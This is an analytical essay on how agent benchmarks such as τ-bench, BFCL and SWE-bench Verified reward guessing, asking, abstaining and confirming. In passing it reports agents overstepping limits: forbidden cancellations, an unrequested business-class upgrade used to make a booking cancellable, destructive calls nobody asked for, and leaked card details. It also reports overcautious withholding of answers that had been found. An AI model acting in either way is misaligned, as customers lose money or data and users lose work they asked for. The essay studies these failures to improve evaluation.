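Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that the model can guess only when a guess is worthwhile. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) They tested four leading models with penalties of 3 and 9, and the models abstained more as the penalty rose. All four still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

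How often smaller models abstain can depend heavily on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stated stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed how often they abstained. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

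So the payoff formula is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular run, but a better guide to which models and methods developers will prefer. It also matters when a benchmark doubles as a training reward, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, even if the model has no information about the payoff. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses this case.

### From answers to actions

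Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out ambiguous requests, such as a question about phones from someone who meant landlines. The customer's request is ambiguous in the same way. But the argument about guessing doesn't depend on that definition. The proof requires only that the model be uncertain which response the grader will accept, and here it is uncertain because the customer could have meant either of the two bookings.

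A bigger difference is that an agent may be able to ask and then finish the job. In an exam, a request for clarification counts as not answering and scores zero, but an agent whose customer replies can cancel the right booking and get the full point. Asking then scores higher than guessing under right-or-wrong grading, by 0.75 to 0.5 in the example. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that guessing does at least as well as asking under most current scoring. That is right for their main examples, AgentBench, WebArena and GAIA, which have no user to reply, but it doesn't hold for every benchmark with final-state scoring.

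Wrong actions can also do more lasting harm than wrong answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) went through logs from agent benchmarks and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, they also observed that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's card details. To the customer, λ might be 0.2 for wrongly cancelling a refundable ticket and 3 for a non-refundable one. The agent should then be about 17% sure before it cancels the refundable ticket and 75% sure before it cancels the non-refundable one. A benchmark with λ = 0 sets both thresholds at zero.

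Telling agents to be careful doesn't solve this if the score still penalizes caution. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, instructs agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the right information.

Other actions are easy to undo, which makes guessing more reasonable. A coding agent can edit a file, run the tests and restore the old version if they fail. If it catches and repairs a wrong guess with probability u, its chance of success rises from p to p + (1 − p)u, or from 0.5 to 0.9 when u is 0.8. This works well for technical mistakes because the tests reveal them. With the two bookings, it doesn't help unless the customer notices and complains. Even then, a final-state score may not count the trouble caused before the repair.

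Long tasks make guessing even riskier because, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out, later steps build on an early assumption that nobody has checked. If an agent makes three independent guesses, each 80% likely to be right, all three will be right only about 51% of the time. One question at the start could therefore help much more than its effect on the first step suggests.

### Full marks for an empty submission

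All of this assumes that the scoring program works as intended. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where one didn't. A task in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world jobs, asked for a summary of a book chapter. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

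Shao and colleagues classify this as an evaluator failure because nothing in the run suggests that the agent was trying to exploit the evaluator. When they rescored the run with a working validity check, the run lost the full point. In terms of the general formula, the original scoring gave stopping the same score as a perfect result, so no attempt at the summary could have scored higher.

It isn't clear how common such errors are. Shao and colleagues found some kind of misleading score in 6 of the 105 WildClawBench runs they audited, but they had picked those runs because they looked suspicious. Scoring can also reward inaction without such an obvious fault. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a study in which an agent that only returned empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench.

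An easy way to find these problems is to run a dummy agent that does nothing and look at every task it passes. Doing nothing will be the correct result in some of these tasks, and the others mistakenly give credit for stopping. A second dummy agent that asks a question on every turn would show whether anyone answers and how many questions an agent can ask before it fails the task.

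## τ-bench: a simulated customer and a database compared at the end

τ-bench tests whether an agent can serve a customer while keeping to a company's rules. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, released it in 2024 with two sets of tasks, one for an airline and one for an online shop. Of the five benchmark families that reports on open-weight models lead with, it is the only one in which somebody answers the agent's questions. If any of the five rewards checking, it should be this one.

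### One airline task from start to finish

In one of the airline tasks, a customer called Mia Li has booked a flight to Los Angeles and now wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day. If the airline can't change the booking, she wants to cancel it and book again. A language model plays Mia, and only that model receives these instructions, which also describe her as concise.

The agent starts with the airline's policy, which gives the current time as 15:00 on 15 May 2024. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. The agent also has read tools, which look up a customer or a reservation, and write tools, which change the database by booking, cancelling or altering a flight.

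A good run would go roughly like this:

1. Mia asks to change her latest booking. The agent finds out who she is and looks up the reservation.
2. The record shows a basic economy ticket from about 18:00 the day before, so the agent tells her that it can't change the flight.
3. Mia asks to cancel and rebook. Only 21 hours have passed since the booking, so the policy allows it.
4. The agent looks up flights to San Francisco and asks which one she wants and how she will pay.
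5. It reads the details back to her, gets a yes, cancels the old booking and makes the new one.
6. Mia has no further requests, and the model playing her ends the conversation.

The scoring program then applies the changes in the task's answer key to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's final database. In some tasks it also searches the agent's messages for required text, such as a refund amount. A run scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

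Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested this program by replaying a successful run. The original run scored 1, and the score fell to 0 when they either corrupted one database write or made a required answer wrong. The program therefore detects wrong results well, as Sierra intended.

### What asking and refusing earn

τ-bench does well on most of the five questions for any benchmark. Every task starts out underspecified for the agent, because the model playing the customer has the instructions. If the agent picked a San Francisco flight for Mia without asking, it would probably book the wrong one and score 0.

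The simulated customer answers the agent's questions, but the quality of the answers depends on how the tester sets up the customer. Zhipu changed the customer's prompt when it tested GLM-4.5. Under its version, if the agent asks for something that isn't in the customer's instructions, such as an order number, the customer should admit to not having it and offer a detail that the instructions do contain. This change seems sensible, and it means more of the agent's questions get a useful answer. It also makes the score harder to compare with one from the standard prompt.

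In many airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the agent should refuse. Leaving the database unchanged then scores 1, and changing it scores 0. In the other tasks, a wrong change and no change both score 0, so an unsure agent loses no points by trying.

Extra questions do little harm to a model's score. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of how to train models through debate, allowed 300 steps per conversation in its τ² tests, far more than a booking needs. The main danger is that the simulated customer ends the conversation too soon, which Zhipu tried to prevent when testing GLM-5.

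So the benchmark does reward an agent for finding out what the customer wants, and an agent that never asked anything would do very badly.

### Confirmation before a write

The airline policy also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before any action that updates the booking database. The shop's policy has a similar rule for cancellations, changes, returns and exchanges.

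An agent can break this rule and still get full marks. If it buys Mia the right ticket without reading the details back, the final database is the same as after a confirmed purchase. Confirmation raises the score only when it reveals a mistake. If an agent already has the details right in 98% of tasks, confirmation can add at most two points, and this gain shrinks as models improve. A real customer would still want the chance to see the price and change their mind.

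Much of the policy is equally hard to enforce by checking the final database. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a second model to check an agent's actions, breaks the airline policy into 43 requirements and classifies 29 of them as matters of process, which depend on the conversation or on something the agent must look up first. *PolicyGuard* uses this count to criticize safeguards that inspect only the details of a tool call. The same criticism applies to final-state scoring, because the database doesn't record what the agent said or looked up.

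*Soteria* (2026), another proposal for enforcing rules while an agent works, describes an airline task in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, upgraded one of them to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both. The run got full marks even though the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown any of the flights, a check the policy requires.

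*Soteria* counts the upgrade as a second violation, but this is less clear. The scoring program compares whole databases, so a match suggests that the answer key included the upgrade. If so, *Soteria* and the answer key differ on what the policy allows. The skipped check is better evidence of a gap in the scoring. Across the 50 airline tasks, *Soteria* counted 29 violations by the same agent running without safeguards.

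*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the airline tasks, in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

A benchmark can score whether an agent confirms an action with the user before taking it. The rubric in *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, penalizes irreversible changes made without a clear sign that the user wanted that specific action. When a company's instructions require confirmation, telling the caller afterwards what the agent has done doesn't count as confirmation.

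### The agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On the retail tasks, the empty agent scored 6%. It passed when the customer asked for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, because the answer key for those tasks is an unchanged database.

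Zhang and colleagues later found a similar result in the retail tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 5 of the 115 tasks, or about 4%, because those five required no database changes and no specific text in the agent's replies.

Zhu and colleagues also found a shortcut in the text check. The scoring program looks for the required words anywhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that prints the whole database passes another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks.

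These results cast doubt on low airline scores much more than high ones. An agent that scores 38% may have no skill at all, but a high score is evidence that the agent refrains from changing the database when it should. In at least 38% of the tasks, the agent should write nothing to the database, so one that always changed something could score at most 62%. An agent that scores 90% must have correctly left the database alone in at least 28% of all tasks, or about three-quarters of those that call for no writes.

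A high retail score isn't evidence of restraint, because an agent that never refused anything could still reach 94%. Model reports often combine the domains into one figure. *MAD-OPD*, for example, averages airline, retail and telecom (a domain Sierra added in τ²). Suppose that telecom has no tasks where inaction is right, and that the shares of such tasks in airline and retail are the same in τ² as in τ-bench. An agent that never held back could then average about 85% if it did everything else perfectly. Readers who want to know about restraint need the airline score on its own.

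Even a high airline score doesn't show whether the agent explained its refusals or simply stopped replying, except in tasks that require particular text.

### Consistency across trials: pass^k

τ-bench also popularized pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task. A company that serves thousands of customers with the same request cares about this more than about the average.

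To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The published figure is the average over all tasks. For a task with 6 successes in 8 trials and k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four successes and 70 ways to choose any four trials, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 0.21.

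Raising the measured success rate to the fourth power instead would give 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. That method overestimates on average, because a measured rate that is too high by chance raises the fourth power by more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. In the same example, pass@4 is 1, because only two trials failed and any group of four must include a success. The two measures are the same only when k is 1. If a tester runs each task exactly four times, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) defines it this way.

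Repeated trials also help because single runs are noisy. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 15 shop tasks with identical settings, it scored 0.733 the first time and 0.867 the second.

pass^k seems to discourage guessing. Suppose every task is like the one with two bookings, where an agent that guesses succeeds half the time and an agent that asks succeeds 80% of the time. The table compares these two agents with the one that does nothing, whose results are from the original airline tasks.

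| Agent | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Asks first | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Does nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

An agent that asks scores 1.6 times as high as one that guesses in a single trial, and more than 6 times as high over four trials. The gap widens only because the guesses vary between trials. An agent that always cancels the refundable booking makes the same guess every time, so it gets the same result on a given task in every trial. If its rule is right in half the tasks, its pass^k stays at 0.5 for any k.

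The agent that does nothing is also perfectly consistent, and at k = 8 it scores higher than the agent that asks. A high pass^k is therefore evidence that an agent is reliable, but not that it checks anything.

### Later versions

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added the telecom domain, in which the customer also has tools. For example, if a customer's phone has no data connection, the agent may have to ask the customer to check the phone's settings or switch off airplane mode. The paper also tied the simulated customer more closely to the state of the phone, so that the customer's answers match what a real customer would see. Agents scored significantly lower when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone.

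This makes conversation even more important to the score, but the agent is asking for facts about the phone ("What does your screen show?") rather than for decisions ("Which booking do you want to cancel?"). An agent could be excellent at getting facts from customers and still guess at what they want. A high telecom score therefore shows that the agent can work with a user, but is only weak evidence that it checks the user's wishes.

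Published accounts of τ² scoring differ slightly. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says the airline and retail domains check the final database and whether the agent conveyed the essential information. *MAD-OPD* mentions only an exact database match, and Im adds a list of required actions. None of them describes a check that the customer said yes.

The tasks have changed more than the scoring. According to the page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* on Kapoor and colleagues' Princeton leaderboard, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. The leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains only the other 26. Some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent scored 0 for correctly refusing and 1 for breaking the rules.

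According to Barres, Sierra released τ³ in March 2026 with voice tests, a new knowledge domain and task corrections from the community. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. These included all seven tasks where the paper had independently found that the policy's wording made more than one outcome defensible. Sierra's fixes changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy.

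*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* objects that the unclear rules will cause the same trouble in new tasks. An agent also can't clear them up by asking the customer, who can explain what they want but can't settle what the airline's rules mean. It would have to ask somebody at the airline.

These revisions make it risky to compare τ² scores from different dates. *MAD-OPD* used a release with more than 75 corrections to the airline and shop tasks. The model that plays the customer also varies. *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, while Im used the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini. A report should name both the release and the customer model.

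The new knowledge domain is τ-Banking, which model reports call τ³-Banking. In the airline tasks, the agent is given the whole policy at the start, but in the banking tasks it must find the relevant rules during the conversation, in a collection of 698 documents according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. An agent can therefore go wrong by acting before it has found the right rule, as well as by guessing what the customer wants.

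The banking score still depends on the result. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes success as a verifiable change of state that complies with policy, so a purchase made without confirmation could pass here too if the outcome is right.

Long conversations may now hurt an agent's reputation more than before, even if they don't lower its score. In its announcement of τ³, Sierra points out that some models take nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy, and that agents needing more turns feel slower and less trustworthy. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost and time per banking task alongside the scores. Those figures are useful to buyers, but they don't distinguish time and money spent on a necessary question from time and money spent on a wasted search.

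### Scoring the same conversations in other ways

One way to address the gaps in final-state scoring is to have a language model read and judge the conversation. Companies often do this already with real customers, because real requests come without an answer key. Im's November 2026 study tested how well such judges do.

Im ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 90 airline and shop tasks from τ². With repetitions and different safeguards, this came to 2,160 conversations. Im scored each one in four ways: with the benchmark's own program, with a model judge that read the transcript, with the same judge also given the policy, and with a simple check that compares whether the task called for a write with whether one took place.

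The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases. But it agreed with the benchmark's program in only 56.2%, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the program marked as failed. In Im's example, an agent cancels a reservation that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, but the judge passes the conversation because it is polite and ends well.

Two people, one of them Im, labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They found 11 with a forbidden write, meaning the agent changed the database when it should have made no changes, and 55 that were correct in every respect. The table shows how each method treated these two groups when the judges could read the full transcript.

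| Method | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check on writes | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own program | 0 | 9 |

The weaker judges passed nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden write when it was given the policy, but it also marked most of the correct conversations as failures, so it was almost useless as a judge in that set-up.

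The simple check's perfect record on forbidden writes is less impressive than it looks, because Im counts a write as forbidden only if the answer key expects none, which is what the check tests. The check did worse on the wider question of whether the agent was right to write or hold back. It caught 24 of the 53 conversations where annotators found that the agent got this wrong, while the benchmark's program caught 40. In most of the conversations the check missed, the agent made a write that the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

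Without safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of shop conversations. The gap probably comes more from the tasks than from the agents' caution, since the shop tasks give them few chances to make a forbidden write. If about 38% of the airline tasks still call for no write, the agents made a forbidden one in roughly half of the conversations where one was possible. Newer models may well do better, but a low rate in the shop would be weak evidence of improvement.

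Im also tried to prevent forbidden writes by having another model check each write before it took effect. If a write kept failing the check, the strictest version of the harness blocked it and ended the conversation. No version significantly reduced forbidden writes. In two shop conversations that Im traced, the checking model rejected legitimate requests because it had received a shortened record, which omitted the order's status in one case and the step where the customer proved their identity in the other.

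Policy compliance was the hardest thing to score. Labeling every conversation compliant would match the annotators about 69% of the time, and none of the four methods did better. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of the conversations at first. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to judge compliance by the final state and disregard missteps that the agent had corrected.

Under that criterion, an agent that makes the right booking without asking the customer to confirm would apparently count as compliant, just as it gets full marks on the benchmark. To find out whether a model asks first, a tester has to check the saved conversations for the customer's yes before each database write.

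## BFCL: tests in which making no function call can be right

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. For some requests, the right response is to call no function. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) list abstaining among the abilities the benchmark evaluates. In a summary for general readers, they add that the top models still stumble when they must "decide when not to act".

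### What an item contains

A BFCL item consists of a user's request, descriptions of the available functions, and the expected calls. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial copy of the benchmark, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The expected call to `calc_binomial_probability` sets n to 20, k to 5 and p to 0.6, so a model that sets p to 60 fails.

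BFCL runs the call in that item and compares the results. It compares most other single calls by structure, parsing each call into an abstract syntax tree that separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that the arguments can then appear in any order, but each value must have the right type.

In conversations with several turns, BFCL compares the effects of the model's calls with those of the expected calls. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes how BFCL runs the two sets of calls on separate copies of a simulated service, such as a file system or a trading account. After each turn, the visible state of the two copies must match, and the model must have obtained every result that the expected calls returned. BFCL does not penalize extra calls that leave no visible difference,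 so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still pass.

The Gorilla project's software page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions of the benchmark. The item counts below come from *BFCL-v4*, a page in the documentation for EvalScope, a separate testing tool.

| Version | What it added | Where holding back can be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single requests written by experts | 240 items with no suitable function |
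| 2 (August 2024) | Requests and functions from users and companies | 884 more items of the same kind |
| 3 (September 2024) | Conversations with several turns | 400 conversations with something missing at first |
| 4 (2025) | Web search, memory and sensitivity to format | No new group |

### Requests that no function fits

BFCL calls the first kind "irrelevance" items. In EvalScope's example, the user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 meters and a height of 5, but the only available function calculates body mass index. A model passes if it answers "25 square meters" or explains that it has no suitable function. It fails if it calls the function with a weight of 10 and a height of 5.

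The expected answer is an empty set of calls, so the program checks only whether the model made a call. If it made none, it passes whether it gave the correct area, gave a wrong one, refused or asked a clarifying question.

The harder items offer a function that nearly fits the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on the 240 original items. They made 17, 11 and 6 errors, all of them needless calls. For example, when a user asked about traffic laws in Texas, one model called a function that searches lawsuits.

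These items test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits the request, but not whether it identifies what the user wants. For the customer with two bookings, the cancellation function fits the request, so a model could get full marks for irrelevance and still cancel the wrong booking.

### Conversations with something missing

The multi-turn items come closer to that case. BFCL includes two altered versions of each of 200 complete conversations. One version omits a detail the user should have given, and the other removes a function the model needs. Under the task definition, the model should ask for what is missing or explain the problem before the script supplies the missing piece on the next turn.

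In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock, and on the next turn names Apple. Liu and Han followed several models through it:

| Model | When the stock is missing | When the user names Apple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Asks which stock | Places the order | Pass |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Looks up the account and declines to guess | Places the order | Pass |
| GPT-5.4, told to act without asking | Orders a stock called "PROM", which the service rejects | Places the order | Pass |
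| Qwen3.6-27B | Guesses Apple and places the order | Makes no call | Fail |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Asks which stock | Checks the price and the account | Fail |

Qwen3.6-27B failed even though it guessed the right stock, because it had nothing left to do on a turn where the program required a call. GPT-5.4 passed after guessing a stock that doesn't exist, since the program skips the first turn and the rejected order changed nothing.

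The missing-function items work the same way. Suppose the user wants to move a file and the move function is missing. A model can pass by explaining that it can't move files, then moving the file once the function appears. It fails if it gives the explanation but only replies in words on the next turn. It also fails if it gets the user the right result by copying the file and deleting the original, but then has no call to make when the function appears.

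Some substitutes are much worse than a copy and a delete. Kovalenko and Redchych counted destructive calls that the task didn't require, where "destructive" covers deleting data, contacting other people, moving money and acting on a vehicle. The small model xLAM-2-3B made 129 of them in the 200 missing-function conversations.

According to Liu and Han, BFCL's developers added a check at the end of October 2024 for the turn in which information is missing, then removed it eight days later. They explained that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the information. The scoring program still imports the old check but never runs it.

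Later papers sometimes describe the benchmark as if it still included the check. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists the check among the official ones, and Kovalenko and Redchych count 203 turns that reward asking for information. These descriptions match the task definition but not the program that Liu and Han traced. BFCL therefore never checks a clarifying question itself, in either kind of item.

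BFCL also gives no credit for asking permission. In 322 of the 734 turns in the 200 complete conversations, the expected answer includes at least one destructive call, such as a purchase or a deletion, with no confirmation beforehand. A model that stops to confirm one of these calls fails the turn, whereas τ-bench's airline policy requires confirmation.

### How many points restraint is worth

EvalScope gives the formula for the overall score in version 4. Web search and memory make up 40% of the score, multi-turn conversations 30%, and the irrelevance items, labeled "hallucination", 10%. Ordinary single calls make up the remaining 20%, split equally between the expert-written items and the contributed ones.

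Half of the multi-turn conversations have something missing at first, so they carry 15 points. Together with the 10 points for irrelevance, this means a quarter of the overall score nominally depends on items designed to test restraint. A model that is otherwise perfect but makes a call in reply to every request can still score 90. It loses the 10 points for irrelevance, but it loses some of the other 15 only if a wrong guess changes the simulated service in a way that a later turn exposes. If BFCL failed every conversation in which the model made a call while something was missing, the same model would score 75.

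The shares for version 3 can be estimated from item counts. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 4,951 items in that version, 1,000 of them multi-turn. The estimates assume that version 3 had the same items testing restraint as version 4.

| Points out of 100 | Version 3, if every item counts equally | Version 3, if expert-written, contributed and multi-turn items each count for a third | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
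| No function fits | 23 | 18 | 10 |
| Something missing at first | 8 | 13 | 15 |

Under either assumption, a model that always called a function lost about twice as many points in version 3 as in version 4. The version therefore matters when a report gives a single BFCL score, as the one on GLM-4.5 does.

### Does restraint cost accuracy on ordinary calls?

Very small models can lose nearly all their ability to make correct calls as they get better at holding back. In *HobbyLM* (2026), a model with 500 million parameters held back on only 15.3% of irrelevance items and got 22.7% of simple calls right. Adding multi-turn conversations to its training data raised the irrelevance score to 90.7% but lowered the simple-call score to 0.7%. Training only on those conversations resulted in an irrelevance score of 95.3% and a simple-call score of zero.

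BFCL's overall score could rise after that collapse. Suppose the model did as well on all ordinary single calls as on the simple ones and scored zero on everything else. With version 4's weights, the original model would get about 6 points overall, and the model that can no longer make a correct simple call would get about 9.5.

Even small models can avoid the trade-off. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) added training examples in which the available function almost fits the request. The model's irrelevance score rose from 75.0 to 89.6, and this was the only fine-tuned version to beat the original model on the BFCL average. However, the same examples made it worse at confirming actions with tools it hadn't seen before.

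The best evidence for larger models comes from Liu and Han's test of GPT-5.4's decisions on 223 paired requests. They count the model as acting only if it tries to change the simulated service, so looking something up counts as holding back.

| Model | Acts when the request is complete (%) | Holds back when something is missing (%) | Official score on the incomplete items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 32.7 |
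| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.8 | 59.2 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 83.4 | 52.0 | 22.9 |

Among the first six models, those that act more readily on complete requests tend to hold back less when something is missing. Gemma-4-E4B is at or near the bottom in both columns, so a model that is reluctant to act doesn't always hold back when it should. The official score ranks the first six in nearly the reverse order, with Qwen3.6-27B first and GPT-5.4 last.

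The comparison isn't quite even, because the two Gemma models ran with BFCL's standard instructions, which tell a model to point out missing details, while the others had no such instructions. Liu and Han also mark GPT-5.4 wrong for asking for approval before a purchase that the user has fully specified. That is consistent with BFCL's rules, but many real users would want to be asked.

An experiment with Gemma-4-31B suggests that a capable model can become more careful with only a modest drop in how often it acts on complete requests. When Liu and Han told it to ask before changing anything if a request was unclear or incomplete, it held back on 70.9% of the incomplete requests, up from 59.2%, and still acted on 95.1% of the complete ones, down from 97.8%. But its official score on the ordinary conversations fell from 65.0% to 58.5%, and its score on the missing-detail items barely changed.

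Part of the penalty for asking comes from the silent user. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced it with a simple program that answers yes or no to proposed actions and answers other questions by repeating the request. Claude Haiku 5.5's average multi-turn score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. The gain was concentrated in the 101 conversations where the program answered at least once. Haiku passed 29 of these, up from 11 under the standard rules.

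Answers from the program didn't help every model. Qwen3-8B received 122 answers, but its score stayed about the same, partly because it often failed to act on them. In 15 of the 38 cases where the program answered yes, the model made no function call.

### What a report should publish

An overall BFCL score can rise because a model chooses functions better, searches the web better or guesses more readily. The multi-turn score can also be misleading. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a model fine-tuned for function calling, averages 70.1% on the multi-turn tests, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64.9%. When Kovalenko and Redchych also counted a conversation as failed if the model made an extra destructive call or repeated a change it should have made once, Llama-xLAM-2-8B fell to 53.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 59.1%.

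A report should therefore give the BFCL version and publish the irrelevance score next to the score for ordinary calls. An average of the two isn't enough, because a model that never calls a function and one that always does can both score 50%, as in Liu and Han's paired test. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) uses such an average.

For the multi-turn tests, a report should give all four category scores and the rate at which the model acted while something was missing. Developers can calculate this rate from the saved logs of a normal BFCL run, using the scoring program that Liu and Han released, which doesn't need a model as a judge. The report should also give the rate at which the model acted on complete requests, because otherwise a model that never acts would look ideal.

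None of these figures measures whether the model asked a good question. RealControlBench uses a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether the reply asks for the missing detail or explains the limitation, and it fails a model that makes a premature call. *UniACE* (2026) also tells its judge to fail a call made when the model should have asked, but it allows the model to infer a missing value from the conversation. That exception is sensible, since a user who gave an order number two messages ago shouldn't have to repeat it. Im's results on τ-bench are a reason to check such judges against human readers before relying on them.

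ACEBench, another function-calling benchmark, which Moonshot reported for Kimi K2, separates incomplete instructions from ordinary ones. *CurateEvo* (2026) describes a Special category for ambiguous or incomplete requests, alongside Normal for basic calls and Agent for longer interactions. According to *LoopTool*, ACEBench scores the Normal category much as BFCL does, by comparing the parsed call with the correct one. That method can't reward a clarifying question, which contains no call to parse. The Special score is therefore the one to look for in a report, but it shows that a model asks for missing information only if a reply must identify what is missing to pass.

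## SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench: hidden tests and nobody to ask

Unlike BFCL, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench don't have even a scripted user. The agent gets one written instruction and works in a container, which is an isolated, disposable copy of a computer system. When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the score depends only on whether they pass.

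The two formats are so similar that one program can run both: Harbor, a framework the Terminal-Bench team built for running agents in containers. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, and its *Core Concepts* gives both benchmarks as examples of collections of such tasks.

### One issue and its tests

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, somebody reported a problem in an "issue", and a developer later fixed it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that included tests. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix.

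OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task from SymPy, a library for doing algebra. SymPy's function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression. According to the issue, it crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code uses a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. Once the agent has edited the code, the harness scores the result in three steps:

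1. It runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this issue, the new test checks that `kernS` turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. This is the same example as in the issue, so anyone who reads the issue knows what the fix has to do.
2. It runs the tests that passed both before and after the human fix. They cover behavior that already worked, and they fail if the agent's edit has broken it.
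3. It counts the task as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

An agent that does nothing scores zero on SWE-bench Verified, because the tests in step 1 fail on the original code by definition. The same agent scores 38% on τ-bench's original airline tasks. A refusal, an unanswered question and a patch that badly breaks the library also score zero on SWE-bench Verified. Since λ (the penalty for a wrong act) and a (the chance of an answer) are both 0, guessing again has a higher expected score than stopping.

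An agent can improve its score on the tests in step 2 by checking its own work. It can run the project's existing tests, find out that its edit has broken something and fix it before finishing. But it has no way to check what the person who reported the problem wants.

### The 2024 screening

Many issues in the original SWE-bench were much less clear than the SymPy one. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user noticed that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asked whether they had missed something. A developer could make the setting work, remove it, or explain that the behavior is intentional. The project's developers decided to phase the setting out and show a warning to anyone who used it. The hidden test requires that warning word for word, including two version numbers. The developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the agent can't see.

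OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove tasks like this. It had 93 Python developers screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and removed every task with a 2 or 3 on either scale, along with tasks that had other major faults.

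| Result of the screening | Share of the sample | Tasks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Issue underspecified | 38.3% | 651 |
| Tests might reject valid solutions | 61.1% | 1,038 |
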